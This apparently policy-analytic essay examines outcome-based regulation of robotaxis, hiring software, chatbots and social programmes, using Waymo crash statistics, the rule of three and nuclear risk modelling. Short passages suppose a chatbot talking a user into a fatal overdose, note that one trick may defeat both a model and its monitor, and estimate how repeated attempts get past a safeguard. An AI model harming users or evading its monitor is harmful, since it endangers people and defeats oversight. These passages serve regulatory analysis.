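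The department focused on behaviour mainly because officials can assess it before they let a vehicle on the road. They can watch how a car approaches a crossing in a simulation, on a test track or in a supervised trial, but they can count injuries only after they happen. The department also found that people describe careful driving in terms of behaviour. British agencies have already adapted the framework that driving examiners use, and the Dutch vehicle authority is considering a comparison with drivers good enough to train as examiners.

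Some people had asked for a numerical target, such as a given percentage fewer collisions than human drivers, or a record as good as that of the safest few per cent. The department decided against this. British trials are too small to show whether a company has met such a target, collision rates vary between types of road, and some police forces' records are unreliable. Any result would also arrive after the decision to authorise the vehicle.

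Authorisation therefore resembles a test standard without a pass mark. The transport secretary must assess outcomes later, by monitoring the vehicles and reporting each year on whether they are meeting the Act's two aims. The draft attaches no automatic penalty to a bad report. The government will have separate powers to demand data and impose sanctions, and the department suggests the principles could help it decide whether a vehicle's behaviour in a collision was good enough.

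The department believes that if vehicles behave like careful and competent drivers, the fleet will be as safe as those drivers and the roads will become safer. This is still a prediction, though the department cites the American crash record of the robotaxi company Waymo as encouraging evidence. A driving test works for people partly because someone who can handle a busy roundabout can usually also recognise a child in a Halloween costume. Software may handle the roundabout perfectly and still fail to recognise the child. The annual monitoring is needed to catch such failures.

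### What respondents disputed

The department had asked for evidence in 2025 and received 80 responses, 65 of them from organisations. The respondents disagreed about the level, according to the department's summary, also titled *Automated vehicles* (2026). Some thought "careful and competent" too low, because it seemed to accept the present number of deaths and because machines don't get tired or look at their phones. Others pointed out that the public expects more of machines, as it does of railways and airlines. Supporters of the standard considered it realistic, and some warned that a stricter one would raise costs and slow deployment. In an earlier government consultation, 56% had supported the standard and 39% had opposed it.

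Respondents also disagreed about what the phrase means. A few noted that the courts have never set an absolute standard for careless driving, so there is none for careful driving. Several companies and trade bodies thought the comparison with humans unnecessary and preferred to rely on the safety case, a structured argument with evidence that manufacturers would submit under the UN regulation. Others wanted regulators to look at measurable outcomes instead of asking whether a machine drives like a person. Some suggested judging the quality of design and testing before launch and comparing vehicles with human drivers later, once there is enough data. That seems sensible and is close to what the department has proposed.

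The consultation on the draft closed on 9 September 2026. ITS UK, a trade association for transport technology, supported the principles in its *Response to the Consultation on Automated Vehicles* (2026) but wanted clear definitions, objective metrics and practical evidence requirements. The Institute of the Motor Industry complained that the draft sets no competence requirements, a type of input requirement, for the technicians who repair and recalibrate the vehicles. Salisbury (2026), in *IMI calls for mandatory competence in automated vehicle safety rules*, reported that MPs debated the subject on 25 November and that the transport minister Justin Madders confirmed that vehicles in use would be monitored. The statement was still a draft then. Parliament must approve the final version, and the Department for Transport expects the wider rules to be in place in the second half of 2027.

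### Hiring and the four-fifths ratio

Most people agree that fewer road injuries are better, but a good outcome is harder to define for software that screens job applicants. A regulator could look at how well the successful applicants do the job, how many suitable people the software rejects, or whether it rejects some groups more often than others. American discrimination law has focused on differences between groups.

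The usual measure compares selection rates, the share of each group's applicants who get through. Suppose 200 men and 150 women apply for a job, and the software passes 60 of the men and 33 of the women. The selection rates are 30% and 22%. Dividing the women's rate by the men's gives a ratio of 0.73. Under guidelines that federal agencies adopted in 1978, a ratio below four-fifths, or 0.8, generally counts as evidence of "adverse impact". The ratio would have been 0.8 if the software had passed 36 women.

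A ratio below four-fifths does not in itself break the law. The employer can defend the software by showing that it tests something the job requires, but may still lose if the applicant can point to an equally good method that excludes fewer people. The ratio can also be low by chance when there are few applicants, and a ratio above four-fifths may still be evidence of discrimination when there are many.

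The software is compared with the most successful group of applicants, not with the recruiters it replaced. If the human recruiters had a ratio of 0.6, the software would be an improvement but would still fall short. By the Productivity Commission's reasoning, that improvement should count in the software's favour, but a rejected woman might reasonably reply that she is entitled to equal treatment, not just to less discrimination than before. The ratio also doesn't measure whether the software picks good employees, since even choosing applicants by lottery would usually produce a ratio close to one.

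New York City requires employers to have this ratio calculated but sets no minimum for it. Under Local Law 144, which the city has enforced since July 2023, an employer that relies heavily on an automated tool to screen candidates must have an independent auditor check it within the year before use. The auditor calculates selection rates and ratios by sex, race or ethnicity, and combinations of the two. The employer must publish a summary and notify candidates who live in the city. A tool with a ratio of 0.5 can therefore comply, provided the employer publishes the figure, although rejected candidates might then use the figure in a discrimination case.

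This is a process standard built around an outcome measure, but the measure does not always describe the employer's own outcomes. Employers that are new to a tool can rely on an audit of other employers' data. Where there is too little real data, the auditor can use test data, and the published ratio then describes the tool's results on a test.

The federal law against disparate impact is still in force, but the government has largely stopped enforcing it. A practice has a disparate impact if it disadvantages a group, and nobody has to prove that the employer meant it to. Congress wrote the concept into employment law in 1991, 20 years after the Supreme Court recognised it. In April 2025 President Trump ordered federal agencies to give such cases low priority, and the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission, which enforces the law, then told its staff to close pending ones by the end of that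 September. Applicants can still sue, because an executive order cannot repeal a statute. But they now have to find the evidence and pay the lawyers themselves, which is hard for someone who may not know that software rejected them.

### Test scores are not outcomes

AI companies and their customers already have many figures that sound like outcomes. For instance, the testing firm Artificial Analysis publishes a "hallucination rate", which is how often a model gives a wrong answer instead of declining to answer. The rate covers only questions the model doesn't answer correctly.

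A buyer would be right to care about this rate, but it does not show which model gives more wrong answers. A model that answers 90 of 100 questions correctly, gets five wrong and declines the other five has a hallucination rate of 50%. A model that answers 50 correctly, gets ten wrong and declines the other 40 has a rate of only 20%, although it gives twice as many wrong answers.

The harm from a wrong answer depends on things that the test does not measure. A wrong date in a pub quiz harms no one, whereas a wrong dose might kill a patient if no nurse checks it. A model that often admits ignorance can also do harm, if someone with chest pains takes "I don't know" as reassurance. If a government set a maximum hallucination rate, that would be a test standard. To turn it into an outcome standard, officials would have to find out how many people acted on the wrong answers and what happened to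 them.

### One model, many uses

A taxi carries passengers and a hiring tool screens applicants, so regulators know roughly where to look for harm. Coglianese and Crum argue that this is rarely true of general-purpose models. In their example of a model that takes restaurant orders, a regulator could limit the number of wrong orders, using human waiters' error rate as the baseline. But once customers start asking about allergens, the model could give one of them a fatal answer while still getting every order right. It might also insult people in other conversations.

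Coglianese and Crum write that performance standards will be incomplete unless the regulator can specify every problem in advance. The regulator would also need some way to test or monitor what the model does, even for problems it did foresee. They conclude that in many cases, perhaps most, performance standards may be as impractical for these models as detailed rules about how to build them.

They do accept that such standards may suit a general-purpose model that a firm uses for one well-defined job, such as checking legal citations. Yoo, who like Coglianese is a law professor at the University of Pennsylvania, expects standards to be set largely one use at a time. He thinks it is unrealistic for one standard to govern cars, health care, employment, finance and criminal law, and notes that even a single industry may need several. A standard for automated driving from the engineering body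 IEEE covers seven common traffic scenarios. It lists 23 attributes that inspectors can check and another six that only real-world use can demonstrate.

Standards for each use would help, but in the restaurant they could easily come too late, because customers can change the use by asking a new question and nobody will tell the regulator.

A better reply is to set the standard for the harm instead of the use. If the law makes a restaurant responsible for allergic reactions caused by wrong information, it doesn't matter whether the information came from a waiter, a printed menu or an ordering system that was only meant to take orders. The regulator then needs to list only the serious ways a restaurant can hurt its customers, which are far fewer than the things people might ask a language model. Coglianese and Crum's objection is therefore weaker where a business such as a restaurant, bank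 or hospital is already responsible for what happens to its customers.

The case for an outcome standard is also strong where no other business comes between the developer and the user. Someone who asks a chatbot at home about mixing two medicines is dealing directly with the company that runs it, which is often the developer. Because that company is itself the deployer, it can't shift responsibility to a separate one. But it serves people with every kind of problem, so a regulator would have to choose a few harms serious enough to count, such as poisonings after bad medical advice, and accept that the standard covers only those.

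Developers would also remain answerable for faults that many businesses share. If a model invents allergen information once in every 100,000 conversations, most restaurants will never notice. If restaurants report these errors, the developer is better placed to see the pattern across thousands of them, and it can retrain the model. Developers would also be answerable for what they promise customers. A restaurant that relied on a developer's claim that the model was safe for allergy questions has a stronger complaint than one that ignored a warning not to use it for them.

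Deliberate misuse is harder to deal with in this way. A criminal who uses a model to plan a cyberattack will not accept a standard for that use, and there may be no legitimate business between the developer and the criminal. If anyone other than the criminal is to be held responsible for the attack, it will usually have to be the developer. The regulator will then have to decide how much the model added to what the criminal could have done without it.

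## How many events it takes to measure an outcome

A regulator that has chosen an outcome and a baseline still has to tell a safe company from a lucky one. If a taxi company injures two people this year and four the next, its cars may have become more dangerous, or the difference may be chance. The regulator can't tell which until it has counted enough events, and that takes longest for the worst harms because they happen least often.

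### Chance and small counts

Suppose a fleet injures three people a month on average, and each injury happens independently of the others. The number in any one month then follows the Poisson distribution, which gives the probability of exactly k events when the average is m:

P(k) = e^(−m) × m^k / k!

Here e is about 2.718, and k! is the product of the whole numbers from 1 to k (0! is 1). If the fleet averages three injuries a month, it has a 5% chance of a month with none and an 18% chance of a month with five or more. A regulator that looked at single months could praise the fleet for one month and fine it for another, even if its driving hadn't changed.

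In practice the regulator knows the count and wants to estimate the average. A 95% confidence interval is a range of averages that fit the count, calculated so that the range contains the true average at least 95% of the time. For a count of three, the interval is about 0.6 to 8.8, so the true average could be a fifth of the count or nearly three times as high. For a count of 100, it is 81 to 122. The margin on each side, as a percentage of the count, is roughly 200 divided by the square root of the count, which gives 20% for 100 events and 10% for 400.

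Even a count of zero puts a limit on the likely rate. When the expected number of events is m, the chance of seeing none is e^(−m), which falls to 5% when m is about three. So if nothing happens in n trials, the regulator can be 95% confident that the true rate is below about 3/n. Statisticians call this the rule of three. For example, a drug that harms none of 300 patients may still harm as many as one patient in 100.

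Independence is a less reliable assumption for software than for people, because cars that run the same software can all fail together, while one driver's drunkenness doesn't make other drivers drunk. According to Understanding AI's *Human drivers keep crashing into Waymos*, the robotaxis of the Chinese company Apollo Go seem to have shut down across Wuhan in April 2026, some of them on freeways, and several crashes apparently followed. When events cluster like this, the true uncertainty is larger than the Poisson formula gives.

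### RAND's calculation

*Driving to Safety*, a 2016 report by Kalra and Paddock for the research organisation RAND, applies this arithmetic to self-driving cars. The American road death rate in 2013 was 1.09 per 100 million miles. By the rule of three, self-driving cars would have to drive about 275 million miles without a death to show that their rate was no higher. A fleet of 100 cars driving day and night at 25 miles per hour would take 12.5 years to cover that distance.

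This is the smallest distance that could show the cars to be no deadlier than human drivers, because it assumes a perfect record. Kalra and Paddock also worked out how far the cars would have to drive to measure their death rate to within 20%, and to prove that they were better than human drivers if they were in fact 20% better:

| What the company wants to show, with 95% confidence | Deaths (1.09 per 100 million miles) | Reported injuries (77) | Reported crashes (190) |
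|---|---|---|---|
| No worse than the human rate, with no events at all | 275 million miles | 3.9 million | 1.6 million |
| Its own rate to within 20% | 8.8 billion | 125 million | 51 million |
| Better than human drivers, if it is really 20% better | 11 billion | 161 million | 65 million |

With the mileage in the last row, the company would have an 80% chance of proving its case. With 5 billion miles, it would have a 50% chance. If the cars were just 5% safer than people, the distance needed for an 80% chance would rise to 215 billion miles, which would take the 100 cars nearly 10,000 years.

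Within each row, the number of events is about the same in every column. Proving a 20% improvement takes roughly 100 events, whether they are deaths or minor crashes. Measuring injuries takes far fewer miles than measuring deaths only because injuries happen about 70 times as often.

Other writers have disputed details of the calculation. *Automated Driving System Safety* (2020) objects that RAND's larger figures rely on the normal distribution, or bell curve, which is inaccurate when there are few crashes. The inaccuracy matters little for a 20% improvement, which involves about 100 deaths, but it matters a lot for a very safe fleet with hardly any deaths. Driverless Future points out that RAND counted deaths rather than fatal crashes, although one crash can kill several people. Counting fatal crashes would raise RAND's figure of 275 million miles to about 300 million.

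*No, you don't need to drive a billion miles* makes a more fundamental objection, that regulators need only good reason to think a self-driving car isn't much worse than a person, not proof that it is 10% safer. New teenage drivers get their licences after a very basic test, although everyone knows they will crash more than experienced drivers. This standard would reduce the distance required, since a company needs about 138 million miles without a death to show that its fleet is no more than twice as deadly as human drivers. But somebody then has to decide that twice as deadly is acceptable for the time being, and a fleet can quickly grow to drive far more miles than one teenager.

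RAND also based its figures on a fixed human death rate, though that rate had fallen since 1994, when it was 1.73 per 100 million miles. A test that took decades would therefore compare the fleet with an outdated human death rate.

### What Waymo's miles can prove

Waymo's cars had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver by the end of June 2026, according to its safety data, which is almost exactly RAND's minimum distance. Waymo reports 95% fewer crashes with a serious or fatal injury (55 fewer) than average human drivers would have had over the same distance in the same areas. That works out at about three crashes, compared with an expected 58.

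Three crashes is a small count, but the gap from the human figure is so large that this hardly matters. If we treat the human figure as exact, the confidence interval for three crashes gives a reduction of between 85% and 99%. Waymo's cars were in about 183 crashes that caused injuries of any severity, where human drivers would have had about 1,024. The same calculation gives a reduction of 79% to 85% for those crashes.

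Waymo has not yet driven far enough to show that its death rate is no worse than that of human drivers. At RAND's national rate, human drivers would have killed about three people over the distance Waymo has driven, so a record with no deaths would only just have been enough. But in September 2025 a motorcyclist hit a Waymo from behind as it left the road to park, was thrown in front of another car, and died in hospital, as Understanding AI reports. Whoever was to blame, one death raises the required distance from 275 million miles to about 435 million. At its current pace of more than four million miles a week, Waymo could reach that in under ten months if nobody else dies. The national rate is also only a rough benchmark for city streets, and Waymo says it has driven too few miles there to publish a separate comparison for deaths.

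Dividing the record by city quickly uses up the evidence. Waymo reports a 100% reduction in serious-injury crashes in three places, but the figure means something different in each:

| City | Driverless miles | Serious-injury crashes expected from human drivers | Waymo's count | Chance of a zero if Waymo were only as safe as people |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Los Angeles | 67.1 million | 10.1 | 0 | Less than 1 in 10,000 |
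| Austin | 21.1 million | 3.6 | 0 | 3% |
| Atlanta | 8.6 million | 1.9 | 0 | 15% |

The Los Angeles result is very strong evidence, but the Atlanta result could easily be luck. The Atlanta evidence was even weaker when CleanTechnica's *Waymo Shares Stunning Safety Update* (2026) quoted Waymo's claim that it had no such crashes there, while human drivers would have had roughly 1.2. At the human crash rate, there would have been a 30% chance of no such crashes.

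Changes over time are just as hard to interpret. Waymo reported 92% fewer serious-injury crashes than human drivers at 170 million miles and 94% fewer at 220 million. At the present human rate, both figures imply about three Waymo crashes, so the percentage may have improved simply because the miles grew while the count stayed the same. Waymo also classes a crash as "unknown" until it obtains the police report, so the latest count may leave out recent serious crashes.

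### Independent checks and disputed benchmarks

Waymo's researchers have published their method in a peer-reviewed journal. *Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only Crash Rates by Crash Type to Human Benchmarks* (Kusano, Scanlon and colleagues, 2025) covers 56.7 million miles, up to January 2025, and sorts crashes into 11 types. The largest reduction was in collisions between vehicles at intersections, where crashes with any injury were 96% lower (the interval was 87% to 99%) and crashes that set off an airbag were 91% lower (76% to 98%). Injury crashes with pedestrians, cyclists and motorcyclists were also significantly rarer. No type was significantly more common than among human drivers, but for rare types this is weak evidence of safety. For example, Waymo's latest data includes nine head-on crashes that set off an airbag, against an expected 13, which is too few to show a difference in either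 direction.

The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research body that American insurers fund, did its own analysis of about 50 million driverless miles from 2021 to 2024, *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026). Waymo's cars had 68% fewer crashes of the kind people normally report to the police than human drivers did, and 81% fewer injury crashes. The reduction was 76% in Phoenix but only 35% in San Francisco, and in Austin the rate was 4% higher, on a small sample. Streetsblog NYC (2026) notes that the San Francisco figure may reflect inconsistency in what counts as a crash worth reporting.

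The IIHS result partly addresses a complaint, reported by Quartz, that most of the evidence comes from Waymo or its partners. Critics also point out that the cars drive only on city streets the company has already mapped. Waymo adjusts the human figures for the parts of each city where its cars drive most, and it compares its cars only with passenger vehicles on similar roads. But its public comparison leaves out freeways, where its cars have driven too little for a comparison. The results therefore don't show how the same software would perform at 70 miles per hour, or in snow, which is rare in the cities studied.

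The result also depends on which human drivers Waymo is compared with. Waymo uses all drivers, including drunk and distracted ones, because nobody records how many miles sober drivers cover. Streetsblog NYC considers "safer than humans" an unappealing standard, and the British government's standard of a careful and competent driver would be harder to meet. A report from Hunter College and the campaign group Open Plans compared Waymo with New York's professional ride-hail drivers and concluded that Waymo's rate of fatal and serious-injury crashes was 1.5 times theirs. According to the newsletter Changing Lanes, a single incident makes up a third of the evidence for that finding. If Waymo's rate was based on three crashes, the true ratio could be anywhere from about 0.3 to 4.4, so the comparison can't show which drivers are safer.

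### Updates change what is being measured

All of these calculations assume that the system being measured stays the same. A company that updates its driving software every few weeks is in effect running a series of different drivers, and Waymo adds their miles together. Waymo replies that pooling versions is normal in car safety research, that recent miles make up most of the total, and that it checks each new release by separate methods before using it. The first two points are fair if the question is whether the service has prevented injuries so far, but they don't help a regulator who wants to know whether last week's update was a mistake.

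Suppose an update doubled the risk of serious injury. Waymo drives about 52 million miles in three months, and at its past rate the expected number of serious-injury crashes over that distance is 0.6. The update would raise that to 1.2, but there would still be a 32% chance of none. The regulator would probably not notice the change before the next update arrived. It would have a much better chance if it counted crashes causing any injury, because Waymo has nearly three of those a week. A doubling would usually be noticeable within about a month, though a 20% increase would take far longer to detect.

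A regulator can use common, minor events as an early warning of rare, serious ones, provided the rates of both rise together. This may not happen if a software update makes a self-driving car better at handling ordinary traffic but unable to recognise a child in the road.

### One conversation in ten million

Suppose a chatbot causes serious harm, such as talking a user into taking a fatal dose of medicine, once in every ten million conversations. A developer that tests the model with 100,000 conversations before release has a 99% chance of seeing no cases. If it sees none, it can conclude by the rule of three only that the rate is below about one in 33,000, which is 300 times the true rate. It would need 30 million conversations without a case to show that the rate is no higher than one in ten million, and about 1.2 billion conversations to show a 20% improvement on that rate.

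A popular chatbot could reach these numbers quickly, though they would be enormous for a car company. A service with 100 million conversations a day would have about ten cases a day, or 3,650 a year, more than enough to measure the rate to within a few per cent. A small company with a million conversations a year would have one case in ten years, too few to show whether its product was better or worse than the large one. A regulator could therefore enforce an outcome standard for this harm against the largest services but not the small ones, unless it pooled the results of every company using the same model.

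The large service's difficulty is finding the cases. Robotaxis have cameras, and a crash leaves a damaged car and usually a witness. But a chatbot user may die at home, and the doctor who signs the death certificate may never learn about the conversation. If one case in 100 is found, the regulator will count about 36 a year instead of 3,650. The trend would still be right if that fraction never changed, but a single well-publicised death could prompt relatives to check old chats, and the count could double even though the chatbot was no more dangerous.

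### Catastrophes that have never happened

AI has so far caused no catastrophe, such as an epidemic started with a model's help. Ten years without one would show only that the average rate is below about 0.3 a year. Showing that the rate is below one in 1,000 years would take 3,000 years without a catastrophe. Counting ten developers separately would reduce that to 300 years, but only if their models were equally dangerous and never changed. Each generation of models is more capable than the last, so a catastrophe-free year with an older model is little evidence about the risk from a newer one.

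Even after the first catastrophe, the regulator wouldn't know whether to expect the next in a few years or a few centuries, because a count of one has a confidence interval from about 0.03 to 5.6. The people the standard was meant to protect would already be dead. A regulator can use a limit on catastrophes to define what a company must avoid, but not to find out in time whether the company is avoiding it.

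Nuclear regulators have the same problem, so they calculate the probability of an accident instead of waiting for one. Engineers list the sequences of failures that could melt a reactor's core and estimate how likely each step is. Suppose, with invented figures, that a plant loses outside power once in 20 years, its backup generators fail in one of 500 such outages, and the operators then fail to restore power in time in one of ten of those cases. Multiplying these gives one meltdown from this cause in 100,000 years. The engineers then add up the estimates for all the sequences they have found. This works because power cuts and generator failures are common enough to count.

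In 1986 the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) adopted the goal that reactor accidents should add no more than 0.1% to the risk of accidental death that people near a plant already face. In practice it uses a simpler figure of one damaged core per 10,000 years of a reactor's operation. These goals guide the NRC's own decisions, and plants aren't fined for exceeding them. The United States had 103 commercial reactors when *Performance-Based Regulation and Regulatory Regimes* (May, 2004) described the system. Confirming the simpler goal by counting damaged cores would have required all 103 to run for about 290 years without damaging one.

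As May explains, the NRC supplements the model by tracking more frequent warning signs, such as unplanned shutdowns, out-of-service safety systems and releases of radioactive material. Its inspectors also spent about 5,000 hours a year at a typical plant with two reactors. Even so, 60% of the NRC staff who answered a survey thought that the newer approach, which concentrates on the greatest calculated risks, would reduce the margin of safety.

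Such a calculation can be wrong if it omits a sequence of events or if a single cause defeats several safeguards together. At Fukushima in 2011, an earthquake cut the outside power and the resulting tsunami flooded the backup generators. AI developers would probably face such shared causes more often. If the same trick works on both a model and the model monitoring it, multiplying their failure rates will greatly understate the chance that both fail.

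Unlike a generator failure, misuse of a model also happens at a time someone chooses. If a safeguard stops 999 in every 1,000 dangerous requests, someone who can make 5,000 independent attempts has a better than 99% chance of getting past it at least once. May notes that security and emergency planning were the hardest parts of nuclear safety to judge by probability, and the deliberate misuse of AI is largely a security problem.

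A regulator could still require developers to make the calculation, because they would have to write down which safeguards they are relying on and how often each one fails in tests. Licensing a model because the final figure was one in 10,000 years would be much less wise. Such a limit would work more like a test standard than an outcome standard, since the regulator would be judging a calculation made before anything has happened, and for AI many of the inputs would still be guesses.

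### Who reports, and what gets counted

Even when events are frequent enough, someone has to report them, and human drivers in the US often don't. IIHS estimates that about half of all crashes and a third of injury crashes go unreported, partly because drivers want to avoid higher insurance premiums. Robotaxi companies have had to report crashes to the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration since 2021, and risk trouble with the regulator if they hide one. Comparing the two sets of records directly therefore makes robotaxis look worse than they are.

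Waymo corrects for this by assuming that 32% of human injury crashes are missing from police records. Without the correction, its reduction in injury crashes would be about 74% instead of 82%, so the main conclusion still holds. IIHS instead removed the robotaxi crashes that an ordinary person wouldn't have reported. It judged that 22% of the 736 crashes on public roads with the automation switched on would normally have been reported to the police.

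The higher premium is a small example of how a penalty for each event also penalizes reporting it. Suppose two chatbot companies each cause 100 serious harms a year. One searches its logs, interviews users and finds 60, while the other waits for complaints and finds ten. If the regulator fines them for each harm they report, the careful company pays six times as much. Both companies then have a reason not to look for harms, even if neither deliberately manipulates its reports, which is a further problem. American aviation avoids some of this by generally waiving the penalty for pilots who promptly report an unintentional mistake to a system run by NASA. Robotaxis have a stronger safeguard because police, hospitals and the other driver may also report a crash, but few chatbot harms have a second witness of this kind.

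Regulators also need to know how many chances there were for something to go wrong. Robotaxi companies must report their crashes but not their miles, and only Waymo volunteers enough mileage data for researchers to calculate a crash rate. IIHS wants the government to require companies to report mileage, and Waymo supports better reporting, according to Axios' *Autonomous vehicles' blind spot* (2026). Without mileage, researchers can still compare the mix of crashes, as *Where ADS Crashes Differ* (2026) does for every company that files reports. They could learn that one fleet has an unusual share of collisions while turning, but not whether it crashes more often than human drivers do. Understanding AI found that Tesla also removes most of the important details from its federal reports, including the description of what happened.

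The incident-reporting rules in the new AI laws of California, New York and the EU require even less. California's definition of an incident mainly covers catastrophic harm, loss of control and stolen models, so it excludes an ordinary case of bad medical advice. The laws also require developers to report incidents but not the number of conversations in which one could have happened. The reports may well alert officials to a new danger, but they can't be used to calculate a rate to compare with a limit.

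Counts can also change when the definition of a reportable event changes. Until 2025, companies had to report it for the federal crash records if a robotaxi scraped its underside on the way into a car park. The government then raised the amount of damage that makes a crash reportable, so a fall in reported crashes since then doesn't necessarily mean that driving has become safer.

The number of recorded software security flaws has risen because people have become better at finding them. More than 100,000 were recorded in 2026 by mid-November, over twice the total for 2025 (Clubic, *Twice as many security flaws recorded in 2026 as in 2025*, 2026). The security firm VulnCheck credits most of the increase to AI, which can search code for errors far faster than people can. Many of these flaws had presumably existed for years. Microsoft fixed more than 1,400 in October alone, more than in any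 earlier full year (Krebs on Security, *Microsoft Patches More Than 1,400 Security Flaws*, 2026). If a regulator had limited the number of flaws a company could record, Microsoft would have broken the rule in the month it did most to make its products safer.

Counting only the flaws that attackers exploit would measure harm more closely. VulnCheck finds that the share of flaws exploited has stayed near 1.4%, so the number of exploited flaws has roughly doubled too. Attackers may be using AI to find and exploit more flaws, or investigators may be noticing more of the attacks. A regulator would have to find out which before deciding whether software companies were doing worse.

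## Tracing a harm to the developer

Even when everyone trusts the count of harms, a regulator has to decide how many to attribute to the developer. Suppose 30 users of a medical chatbot take a dangerous overdose in a year. Some would have done so without the chatbot. Others acted on its advice, but the advice may have been wrong because the company that built the app gave the model an outdated list of doses. The regulator therefore needs to know which overdoses would have happened anyway and which company caused the rest. Governments have more experience with the first question, and two British schemes handled it in opposite ways.

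### Troubled Families and its 99% success rate

After riots in parts of England in August 2011, Prime Minister David Cameron promised to "turn around" the lives of the country's 120,000 most troubled families by 2015. The government gave the work to 152 councils and tied part of their funding to results. A family qualified if it was involved in crime or antisocial behaviour, had a child missing school and had an adult on out-of-work benefits. Two of these were enough if the family also cost public services a lot of money or had serious health problems.

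According to the National Audit Office's *The Troubled Families programme* (2016), a council could receive up to £4,000 per family. In the first year, £3,200 of this was a fee for taking the family on and £800 was a reward for success. By the third year, the fee had fallen to £1,600 and the reward had risen to £2,400. A council earned the full reward if an adult left benefits and stayed in work for three or six months. It earned most of the reward if the children were attending school, antisocial behaviour had fallen by 60% and youth offending had fallen by a third. The council didn't have to show that the improvement lasted.

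Councils reported their own results. By May 2015 they had claimed success for 116,654 families out of a target of 117,910, or 98.9%, and the government had paid them £253 million in fees and £125 million in rewards. Officials checked 2,367 claims and rejected 115, about 5%, so most claims probably met the rules. But 98.9% was not really a success rate, because councils could work with more families than their target, and the government didn't record how many extra families they took on or how many they failed to help. A council with a target of 1,000 could have worked with 1,500 families, succeeded with 1,000 and reported 100%.

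The government's own evaluators found almost no effect. *National Evaluation of the Troubled Families Programme* (Bewley, George and colleagues, 2016) compared participants in 56 council areas with people from similar families, mostly ones that had just missed qualifying. The evaluators used propensity score matching, which means they estimated how likely each person was to join the programme from records of benefits, work, convictions and so on, then compared participants with non-participants who had been about equally likely to join. A year after joining, 46.3% of adults in the programme were claiming out-of-work benefits and 38.0% had a job, compared with 46.5% and 39.5% of the comparison group. Neither difference was statistically significant, and the evaluators found no consistent effect on school attendance, offending or the number of children in care.

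The councils' and evaluators' figures can both be right. Parents find jobs and teenagers grow out of crime without a council's help, and families probably joined when their lives were unusually bad. Councils could claim a reward for all of these improvements. The evaluators subtracted the ones that also happened in the comparison group.

The evaluation had its own weaknesses. Councils volunteered for it, their data was patchy, and some families were probably still receiving help after 12 months. The margin of error allows for a fall of up to 2.1 percentage points in benefit claims, which would still be far short of turning around 99% of families. Bewley and colleagues caution that their results alone are not conclusive, though a separate analysis of survey data agreed with those results.

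Ministers also claimed that the programme had saved taxpayers £1.2 billion. Officials reached this figure by multiplying the average fall in public spending per family in seven councils, £11,200, by 105,671 families. They assumed that none of the fall would have happened without the programme, and they left out its cost. Staffordshire reported a fall of nearly £49,000 per family, while no other council reported more than £18,000. MPs on the Public Accounts Committee later said the saving was overstated (*MPs slam DCLG's claimed savings under Troubled Families programme*, Public Finance, 2016).

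### The Peterborough prison bond

The Ministry of Justice had already tried a better design in 2010, when it launched the world's first social impact bond. Under this kind of contract, investors pay for a service and the government repays them only if it works. Trusts and foundations invested £5 million in the One Service, which supported men leaving Peterborough prison after sentences of less than 12 months.

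The contract counted every reconviction in the year after release, so the service got some credit if a man who would normally have been convicted five times was convicted only twice. Independent assessors compared the total with that of similar men released from other prisons, using the same kind of matching as the Troubled Families evaluators. The Work Programme had relied on a forecast of how many people would find jobs anyway, whereas the Peterborough assessors measured what happened to people without the service. Men could refuse help, but the assessors still counted those who did, according to Barrow Cadbury Trust's *Peterborough social impact bond shown to cut reoffending and make investor returns*. The service therefore couldn't improve its figures by helping only the easiest cases.

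Investors would receive an early payment if reconvictions in any one group of prisoners were at least 10% lower than in the comparison group, according to QinetiQ's *Peterborough social impact bond report* (2014). Otherwise, they would be paid only if reconvictions fell by 7.5% across all groups. The first 1,000 men had 142 reconvictions per 100 men, against 155 in the comparison group, according to Alliance magazine. That was 8.4% fewer, so investors did not receive the early payment. The final reduction was 9%, and investors got their money back plus 3% a year, according to Civil Society's *Peterborough social impact bond investors repaid in full* (2017).

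Luck could still have affected the payment. There were about 1,420 reconvictions where the assessors expected 1,550. If each reconviction were independent, that result would be consistent with a true reduction of anywhere from 4% to 13%, a range that includes both of the contract's thresholds. The real range is wider, because a few persistent offenders account for many convictions. But investors at least received nothing for men who would have stayed out of trouble anyway. If the Troubled Families rewards had depended on a comparison like this, councils might have earned very little of the £125 million.

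### What a comparison group costs

Money is the smallest part of what an evaluation requires. For the second phase of Troubled Families, from 2015 to 2020, the government set aside £2.8 million for evaluation out of a budget of £920 million, or about 0.3%. That paid for surveys, case studies and a matched comparison. The Ministry of Housing, Communities and Local Government's *National evaluation of the Troubled Families Programme 2015-2020* (2019) found that around two years after joining, 1.7% of children in the programme were in care, compared with 2.5% of the comparison group. Among adults, 1.2% had received a prison sentence, compared with 1.6%. There was still no clear effect on employment. The ministry was judging its own programme, but small effects on a few serious outcomes are much easier to believe than a claim of 99% success.

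Slow evaluation is a bigger problem. The government expected the first findings on Troubled Families in early 2014 but published the evaluation in October 2016, more than a year after councils made their last claims. Peterborough's final results came out in July 2017, about 12 months late, according to Webster (2017). An AI developer could replace its model several times during such delays.

A comparison also requires people who go without the service. The ministry had planned to include a third group of Peterborough prisoners, but the government then began supervising short-sentence prisoners across England and Wales after release, which left no untreated group to compare them with. Chatbots may already be so widely used that no comparable group remains. Where most people use one, those who don't are likely to be older or more suspicious of technology, and they may also differ in their health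 and finances.

A regulator could instead compare the users of different models, or have a developer withhold an update from a random sample of users for a few weeks. Withholding an update should be fairly cheap, because software companies already run such experiments to see which version of a product people prefer. It would show whether the new version is more harmful than the old one, but not whether either is worse than having no chatbot. To study deliberate misuse, researchers can give some volunteers a model and others only a search engine, then ask both groups to attempt a harmless task that resembles the dangerous one. This measures how much the model helps the volunteers, who may be more or less skilled than real criminals.

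### When a model raises a risk by half

Suppose a comparison group shows that 20 of the medical chatbot's users would have taken an overdose without it. The chatbot has raised the risk by half, from 20 cases to 30. Epidemiologists, who study the causes of disease in populations, would call this a relative risk (RR) of 1.5. They calculate the share of cases that would not have happened without the exposure, known as the attributable fraction, as follows:

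Attributable fraction = (RR − 1) / RR

Here it is 0.5 divided by 1.5, or one third. Ten of the 30 overdoses are extra, but the comparison can't show which ten.

Someone who sues for an injury must usually prove that the defendant more likely than not caused it (the "balance of probabilities"). If these statistics are the only evidence, each of the 30 users can show a probability of only one in three, so all 30 lose and the developer pays nothing for the ten extra overdoses. That probability exceeds one half only when the relative risk is above two. At a relative risk of 2.1 it is 52%, so all the users could win, although nearly half of them would have taken an overdose anyway.

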